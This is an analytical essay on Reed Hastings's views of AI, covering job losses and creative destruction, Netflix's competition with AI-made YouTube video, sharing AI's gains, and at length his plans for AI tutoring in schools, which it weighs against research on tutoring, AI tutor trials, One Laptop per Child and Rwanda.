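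Companies must also still need people to do the extra work. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies doctors' labour markets, thinks most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run because they combine many tasks, and automating one leaves more time for the others. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Herpfer makes an exception for AI that can do everything a person can, and Hastings expects AI to become better than people at basically all thinking. Once it does, extra demand for software will mean more work for AI. Some jobs are already close to this point. Mousa notes that machines make 94% of Facebook's decisions about which posts to remove, and 98% of Instagram's.

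### How far he agrees with Amodei

In 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The notes to Graham Bensinger's interview, describing the openness that attracted Hastings to Anthropic, put the possible loss at 20% of all white-collar jobs. The two figures could describe the same loss if about 40% of white-collar jobs are entry-level.

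Hastings admires Amodei's warning more than he agrees with it. He talks about jobs changing and demand growing, and Amodei has since moved towards him, arguing that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. They still disagree, partly because Hastings's examples are whole professions, whereas Amodei was talking about beginners. Both could be right, because a profession can grow while hiring fewer beginners, and the software figures look a little like that. But this could leave too few experienced engineers in 2040, since they can only come from today's beginners.

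### Companies attacking each other

Hastings told Edgecliffe-Johnson that executives will be able to either cut their workforce in half and stay in the same business or use the added capacity to expand against their competitors. He seems to prefer expansion. On Possible he cited Ted Sarandos's view that Netflix gains more from making its programmes 10% better than from making them 50% cheaper. He also expects AI to make it easier for a newcomer to produce everything an established rival makes, so "you're going to see a lot of companies attacking each other".

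He calls the result "the great act of creative destruction". The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the term "creative destruction" famous in 1942 for the way new companies and products wipe out old ones. Hastings did this himself when Netflix displaced Blockbuster, a video rental chain that had once been 50 times its size and had nearly put it out of business by copying its service and slashing prices. Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010.

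Expanding is good advice for any one company, but companies can't all grow at each other's expense, so the advice doesn't show what will happen to jobs overall. Blockbuster employed about 84,000 people at its peak, while Netflix had about 14,000 employees at the end of 2024 and served far more customers. The comparison exaggerates the loss because Netflix also pays for productions that employ many people outside its staff. Still, creative destruction can give customers something better while leaving fewer jobs.

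In March 2026, while still chairman of Netflix, Hastings named AI-made video on YouTube as a main risk to the company, according to TheWrap's *Netflix's Reed Hastings Says Streamer's Biggest Threat Is YouTube's AI Content*. He fears such video will become "cool and sexy enough" to take up all of young people's time, and YouTube is free. He says Netflix must use AI to improve its storytelling enough to be worth paying for.

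This doesn't contradict his view that entertainment will last, because people can go on making and watching videos without paying Netflix for them. He may even understate the threat to Netflix. He told Hoffman that cheaper film-making tools have raised production values without producing more hits. But Netflix's subscribers pay partly for expensive-looking production, and AI will let amateurs match it. YouTube was already ahead in July 2025, with 13.4% of American television viewing to Netflix's 8.8%, according to the ratings company Nielsen.

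### Why he worries about voters

Hastings fears that very rapid change radicalises voters, as he thinks globalisation did. Research on American trade with China supports him. In 2020 the economist David Autor and three colleagues reported that the congressional districts most exposed to Chinese imports had been more likely to replace moderate politicians with more extreme ones. The imports also made clothes and televisions cheaper across the country, but most shoppers hardly noticed the savings, while people in towns that lost their factories felt the loss acutely.

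AI could repeat this even if Hastings is right about radiologists and engineers. A country can gain more jobs than it loses and still have millions of angry people, because an insurance clerk laid off at 50 is unlikely to get one of the new jobs in software. Office workers live mostly in and around large cities, and many know how to lobby a government, so politicians may respond to them sooner than they did to factory towns, though not necessarily well.

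### Sharing the abundance

Still, Hastings thinks the next 20 years will "usher in this era of abundance". He imagines AI helping develop nuclear fusion, better solar power and better batteries, robots building custom houses, and software doing the work of tutors and doctors, all at much lower cost. People would then have time and money for new problems.

Part of this conflicts with his advice about the trades. Robots that can build a house cheaply can presumably do much of its wiring and plumbing, so either electricians' jobs won't be safe for 20 years or cheap robot-built houses will arrive late. Land and planning permission also account for much of the cost of a house in many cities, and better robots won't make either easier to get.

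Hastings says the political challenge is to share the gains, between rich and poor within a country and between countries. He doesn't seem to have proposed a way to do it. Falling prices help only people with income to spend, and those who lose their jobs may have none. PWS mentions one proposal, Elon Musk's idea that governments could make universal high-income payments if automation raises output enough. Without some such policy, abundance could work much as globalisation did, making goods cheap for everyone but ruining some people.

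He says he has no great solution for the international half of the problem. He expects the United States and China to dominate AI, and thinks an "America First" policy harms the United States in the long run because the country needs strong allies. He advises countries such as Canada, Belgium and Estonia to work together and adopt AI as fast as they can. England, he says, industrialised ahead of France and China with a fraction of their population because it adopted the new machines most aggressively.

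Belgium would have been a better example for him. It was the first country in continental Europe to industrialise, largely by copying English machines. The Belgians soon built those machines in their own factories, but a country that adopts AI today will mostly rent it from American or Chinese companies, including Anthropic, and will pay them a good part of its gains in fees.

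## How does he think AI will change schools and what children should learn?

Hastings thinks software should teach each child individually and teachers should stop lecturing to whole classes. He would keep adults in schools to help children grow up. He made this case most fully in a live recording of the podcast Class Disrupted at an education technology conference in San Diego on 14 April 2026. The event page, ASU+GSV Summit's *Class Disrupted Live* (2026), advertised "pragmatic optimism", but he began by discussing what had gone wrong.

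### Twenty-five years of school reform

Hastings chaired California's State Board of Education in the early 2000s, when a new federal law, No Child Left Behind, made states test pupils every year and hold schools responsible for the results. He told Horn, in *Reed Hastings on What It Will Take for AI to be Different*, that there was some real progress at the time. He praised Roy Romer, who ran the Los Angeles schools for a record seven years and raised test scores. Over the next five years, Hastings watched new administrations dismantle Romer's programmes whether or not they had worked. He blames a "hero syndrome", in which a city celebrates one reformer and that person's successors undo the work. He said there was "very little to show for" his own efforts on the board.

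He has also spent about 25 years supporting charter schools, which receive public money but run independently of school districts. Recall's *Why AI Is an Even Bigger Deal Than You Think* (2026), a summary of his TED conversation in July, reports him saying that a billion dollars of investment did not improve educational outcomes. That may understate what charter schools have achieved. In 2023 researchers at Stanford's CREDO centre found that charter pupils gained the equivalent of 16 more days of learning a year in reading, and six more in maths, than similar pupils in nearby district schools. Those gains are small, though, and most American children don't go to a charter school.

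His experience with DreamBox, maths software he backed that let children move at their own pace, seems to have shaped his present view most. In extracts from his San Diego talk published by Shimabukuro, who edits an online journal, Hastings says school districts kept asking for the self-pacing to be switched off. They wanted the software to bring slow pupils up to grade level, but a child who got ahead would be bored and disruptive in class.

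The districts were behaving sensibly, because a teacher with 25 seven-year-olds has to give one lesson, and a child who has already finished the year's maths makes that harder. Hastings estimates that in such a class a third of the children are behind, a third are bored and only a third are at the right level. The thirds are probably a rough guess, but any teacher would recognise the problem.

### The teacher as drive shaft

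He explains these disappointments with the history of factories. A steam-powered factory had one engine that turned an overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with one electric motor but kept the shaft, and output rose very little. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and run one without turning the rest. The economic historian Paul David, who made this story well known in 1990, dated the gains to the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

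Hastings thinks the teacher lecturing a class, "the sage on a stage", is an outdated method. Schools have kept it and fitted computers around it, so the computers have made little difference. He wants people to be brave enough to try a school with no lecturing at all.

Software would replace whole-class instruction with individual tutoring and a daily lesson plan for each child, but much of the day, including play and group projects, would stay the same. Teachers would become experts in social and emotional learning, since the software would cover "the stuff that's tested". At TED he added that most pupils still need people in the classroom, and that schools could address worries about screens by using offline tablets or restricting internet access for under-16s.

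The factory story explains the past quite well, but it makes his view hard to disprove, because he can blame any failure of classroom software on the classroom. Factory owners knew that a small motor could turn a lathe before they tore out the drive shaft, but nobody has yet shown that software can teach an ordinary seven-year-old for most of a school day. The comparison also leaves out some of what teachers do, such as noticing that a child is upset or getting a reluctant one to start.

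Justin Reich, an education researcher at MIT, agrees with much of Hastings's history but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All (with Justin Reich)* (2026), he reviews a century of excitement about filmstrips, radio and online courses, and uses interviews with 120 teachers and students. He finds that new tools usually extend old habits, bring modest gains and help affluent schools most. Hastings would reply that this is why schools have to abandon those habits. But factories that kept the shaft eventually lost business to those that didn't, while a school district rarely closes because another one teaches better. Hastings's own DreamBox story is a good reason to expect Reich to be right for some time.

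### Fifty children with a tutor each

Hastings is paying for an experiment to find out how much children could learn under ideal conditions. The plan is to give each of 50 ordinary second-graders (about seven years old) from an ordinary school a personal human tutor for the whole school day for a full year. The tutors may use any teaching technique or motivational trick that is moral and legal. The head of Recess, an education company, is running the project.

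It costs about $100,000 per child, or roughly $5 million in all. Hastings accepts that no school system could pay this. He wants the result to give AI developers a target and to prove to everyone else that children could be learning far more than they do. He suspects they will learn twice as much.

In April the project was still recruiting tutors, and no results seem to be public. Even if the tutoring began in autumn 2026, a full school year would not end until summer 2027.

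His guess is less precise than it sounds. He said doubling would roughly mean that an eighth-grader, aged about 14, knew as much as a typical high-school student does today. But a child who learned twice as fast from first grade would finish all twelve grades by the end of sixth grade, and finishing them by the end of eighth would mean learning only one and a half times as fast.

### Bloom's two sigmas

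At TED, Hastings cited Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago whose work is a major source of the idea that tutoring can transform ordinary pupils. According to Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, Bloom claimed in 1984 that tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigmas". A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of two would lift an average pupil above about 98% of an ordinary class. Bloom thought most children could learn much more than they did. He challenged researchers to find a cheaper method that worked nearly as well as a tutor, and Hastings hopes AI will be that method.

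Bloom's evidence was thin. It came mainly from two doctoral students' experiments, which lasted only a few weeks. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* points out that the pupils studied two narrow topics, cartography and probability, both completely new to them. Beginners improve quickly, and a few good lessons raise scores on one small topic much more than scores on a general maths test. The researchers also wrote the tests themselves.

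Later work found smaller but still useful effects. In 2020 Andre Nickow and two colleagues combined 96 randomised trials of tutoring and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring* calls Bloom's figure a vast overstatement but defends tutoring as a powerful tool. It also quotes the education writer Frederick Hess, who says two sigmas would mean more than a year's learning for young children and about five years' for high-school students.

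How hard it is for children to learn "twice as much" depends heavily on their age. Seven-year-olds normally improve by about one standard deviation in a year, so Hastings's pupils would need to gain roughly one more. That extra gain is half of what Bloom promised and nearly three times the average in the trials. Teenagers progress much more slowly on such tests, so doubling their progress is easier, and the tutoring organisation Saga has already done it. LA School Report describes two trials in Chicago high schools, each with over 2,500 students, in which recent graduates taught maths to two students at a time for an hour a day. In the first, tutored students made roughly twice a normal year's progress in maths, but this moved them up by only about six percentile points.

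Saga's tutoring cost about $3,500 a student. My Backyard News (2026) reports on a cheaper version in which students alternated daily between a tutor and maths software. Each tutor could take four students instead of two, and the programme cost 30% less while producing nearly as large a gain. This is some of the best evidence for Hastings's view, because software replaced half of the human tutoring without much loss. But every student still saw a tutor every other day, and the tutor may be why they kept working on the software days.

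Large programmes have done worse. The Hechinger Report describes a study in which researchers randomly chose 9,000 students for tutoring in 2023–24 and compared them with 11,000 who went without. The tutored students gained only one or two extra months of learning. UChicago Education Lab's *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Findings Report* (2025) calls the findings preliminary. The gains were small partly because students got far fewer hours of tutoring than planned. Districts may cut the hours further now that federal pandemic money has run out. David Blazar of the University of Maryland, who studied all 24 of the state's districts, says in EdSurge's *What Happens to High-Impact Tutoring When the Pandemic Money Is Gone?* that districts are more likely to use bigger groups and hold fewer sessions than to cancel tutoring.

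Hastings's experiment avoids this problem because his pupils will have a tutor all day. No trial in Nickow's review tested anything so intensive, so the usual gain of 0.37 standard deviations is a poor guide to his results. Fifty pupils are also enough to detect a doubling. If he compared them with 50 similar children, the margin of error would be about 0.4 standard deviations, which is well below the gain he expects, although he could easily miss a gain of ordinary size. He talks of comparing their progress with the usual one grade a year, but a comparison group from the same school would be better because parents who accept a free tutor for a year may differ from those who refuse.

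Even a clear success would show only what a devoted adult can do with one child. To support his argument, he would still have to show that software can do the same.

### When the tutor is software

Trials of AI tutors have had very mixed results. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave 194 physics students one lesson with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a well-run class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. Hastings hopes for this kind of doubling, but the study covered only two lessons and tested some of the most capable students in the world.

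In Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school students. Compared with classmates who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam they took on their own. Many had just asked the chatbot for answers. A second version that gave hints instead avoided this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practiced without AI.

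Human supervision seems to help. In five British secondary schools, Google's LearnLM model drafted messages to pupils, and a team of 17 human tutors checked the drafts before they went out. The tutors approved about three-quarters of them with little or no change. Pupils who had this help then solved 66% of problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those who had only human tutors. The World Bank's *The future is Africa* reports significant gains in Edo, Nigeria, after six weeks of AI tutoring with teachers' guidance. The comparison pupils had no extra lessons, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra study time.

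Other good evidence is limited. *Five Years of Tutoring Research*, from NSSA, a tutoring research group at Stanford, finds little rigorous evidence on AI that tutors children entirely by itself. It also notes that older learning software can bring modest gains, but that pupils often use it too little to benefit.

Hastings would wait for good AI tutoring, which he expects to come from general improvements in AI and not from special teaching products. He told the San Diego audience that AI will be twice as good in a year at whatever it can't do today. *A Conversation with Reed Hastings on AI, Education, and the Future* (Downes, 2026) quotes an October interview in which he predicted that within two or three years an AI avatar would join a podcast and talk like any other guest.

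He is probably right that the models will explain things better. But the Turkish students already had a chatbot that could explain the maths, and they used it to avoid thinking. A more intelligent tutor will help only if it can also get children to make an effort, which is the part of teaching Hastings wants to leave to adults. If software can do that too, his reason for keeping so many adults in schools is weaker.

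New York City and Los Angeles have moved away from Hastings's approach by pausing pupils' use of AI. Yvette Renteria of the children's media charity Common Sense Media supports a pause, and says in EdSurge's *Does an AI Pause Protect Students, or Leave Some Behind?* (2026) that her organisation's testers have not yet found a chatbot that is valuable for children's learning. However, the charity's survey found that more than half of the teenagers whose school had blocked an AI tool went on to use it on their own devices. A pause may therefore leave pupils using ordinary chatbots, the kind that did the most harm in Turkey.

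### Tablets in Rwanda

Hastings also supports a project to teach children in Rwanda with tablets. He doesn't appear to have published its design, a start date or any results. He looks beyond rich countries because software is cheap to copy. In Kibera, a very poor part of Nairobi, a home may be a few sheets of corrugated metal, yet people's phones run much the same apps as American ones. He says that if software could do all the work of teaching, "we can share that with the entire world."

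One Laptop per Child made a similar promise in 2005. The charity designed a cheap, sturdy laptop for children in poor countries, and Rwanda received more than 200,000 of them. The best test was in rural Peru, where Julian Cristia and colleagues compared schools that had the laptops with similar schools that didn't. After 15 months, children in the laptop schools were no better at maths or reading than those in the other schools, and a follow-up about ten years later found no significant effect on their progress through school.

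Hastings replies that One Laptop per Child came too early. This is partly right, because the laptops couldn't teach. But better software worked in poor places before today's AI existed. In 2015 Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues ran a lottery for places at after-school centres in Delhi, where a program called Mindspark matched lessons to each child's level. In four and a half months, the lottery winners gained 0.37 standard deviations more in maths than the losers. The centres also had staff who taught small groups and made sure the children turned up.

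The World Bank's *From Investments to Integration* (2026) describes the Rwandan government's effort to get schools to use the machines they already have, which has proved harder than buying them. Offline tablets would avoid the cost of internet access, but a cheap tablet can't run the strongest AI models, which need a data centre. Pupils in Rwanda might therefore get a much weaker tutor than the avatar Hastings imagines.

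Anthropic has its own programme in Rwanda, with the training company ALX and the government. Teachers learn to use tools such as Claude to plan lessons and improve their teaching, according to the Ministry of Education's *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*. The partners have reported first-year results (Whitehead, 2026, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*). Because the programme helps teachers do their present job, it can't show whether software could take over the teaching.

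### Does chess carry over to history?

Hastings's favourite example of AI tutoring is chess. He says young players are getting better because AI tutors them individually, and that the same "could be true for biology and history tomorrow."

Chess is unusually well suited to teaching by machine. A chess program can tell a child within seconds that a move was bad and show a better one, and the child's rating tracks their progress. But AI is only one reason young players improve. Online play has given children far more opponents, and most top juniors have human coaches. Gukesh Dommaraju, who became world champion at 18, trained without chess programs until he was roughly grandmaster strength, because his coach wanted him to think for himself.

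Parts of biology resemble chess, since a pupil either can or can't work out how a trait passes from parents to children, but a history essay has no such clear-cut score. AI can still comment on the essay, and Brazil has tested something similar. *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* (Vota, 2026) describes a trial in 178 public schools, where economists randomly chose which schools got an AI tool that gives feedback on essays. Scores rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is worth having at a low price but far from a doubling.

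Children who spend their evenings on chess also chose to play it. Schools have to teach fractions to children who would rather be elsewhere, and those children are the least likely to open learning software on their own. Hastings's timetable would at least put them in front of it every day.

### What he would teach

Hastings, a former maths teacher, thinks schools have gone too far towards science and technology. Bowdoin News' *Reed Hastings ’83 on AI Shifting Focus Back to the Humanities* (2026) quotes him saying that these subjects "practically took over" and that a return to history and literature may follow. If he had a three-year-old today, he would be "doubling down on emotional skills", because he believes AI will overtake people at thinking before it matches them at feeling.

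Schools can teach emotional skills to some extent. In 2011 Joseph Durlak and colleagues reviewed 213 school programmes and found better behaviour and higher marks among pupils who took part. But in a trial in 85 British schools, pupils whose teachers were trained to give mindfulness lessons had no better mental health than pupils who had the usual lessons. A school that left academic teaching to software and had its teachers concentrate on emotional skills would be relying on methods that sometimes fail.

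In a video for Britebound, Hastings advises middle and high school students to use AI to make things, such as a business plan, a room design or a recipe. But he told Horn in 2025 that schools should also give children a foundation of knowledge that doesn't depend on technology, along with citizenship and social skills.

Good evidence supports teaching that foundation. In 1988 Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie asked 64 American pupils to read a passage about a baseball game. Weak readers who knew a lot about baseball understood the passage better than strong readers who knew little. Likewise, a child who knows some history is better able to notice when an AI's account of it is wrong.

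The humanities fit awkwardly with the rest of his plan, though. Children usually learn history and literature partly by arguing about a book or an event they have all studied, which is difficult if every child is on a different lesson. Software also has the least to measure in these subjects. The best evidence for his model of schooling comes from maths, the kind of subject he thinks schools already favour too much.
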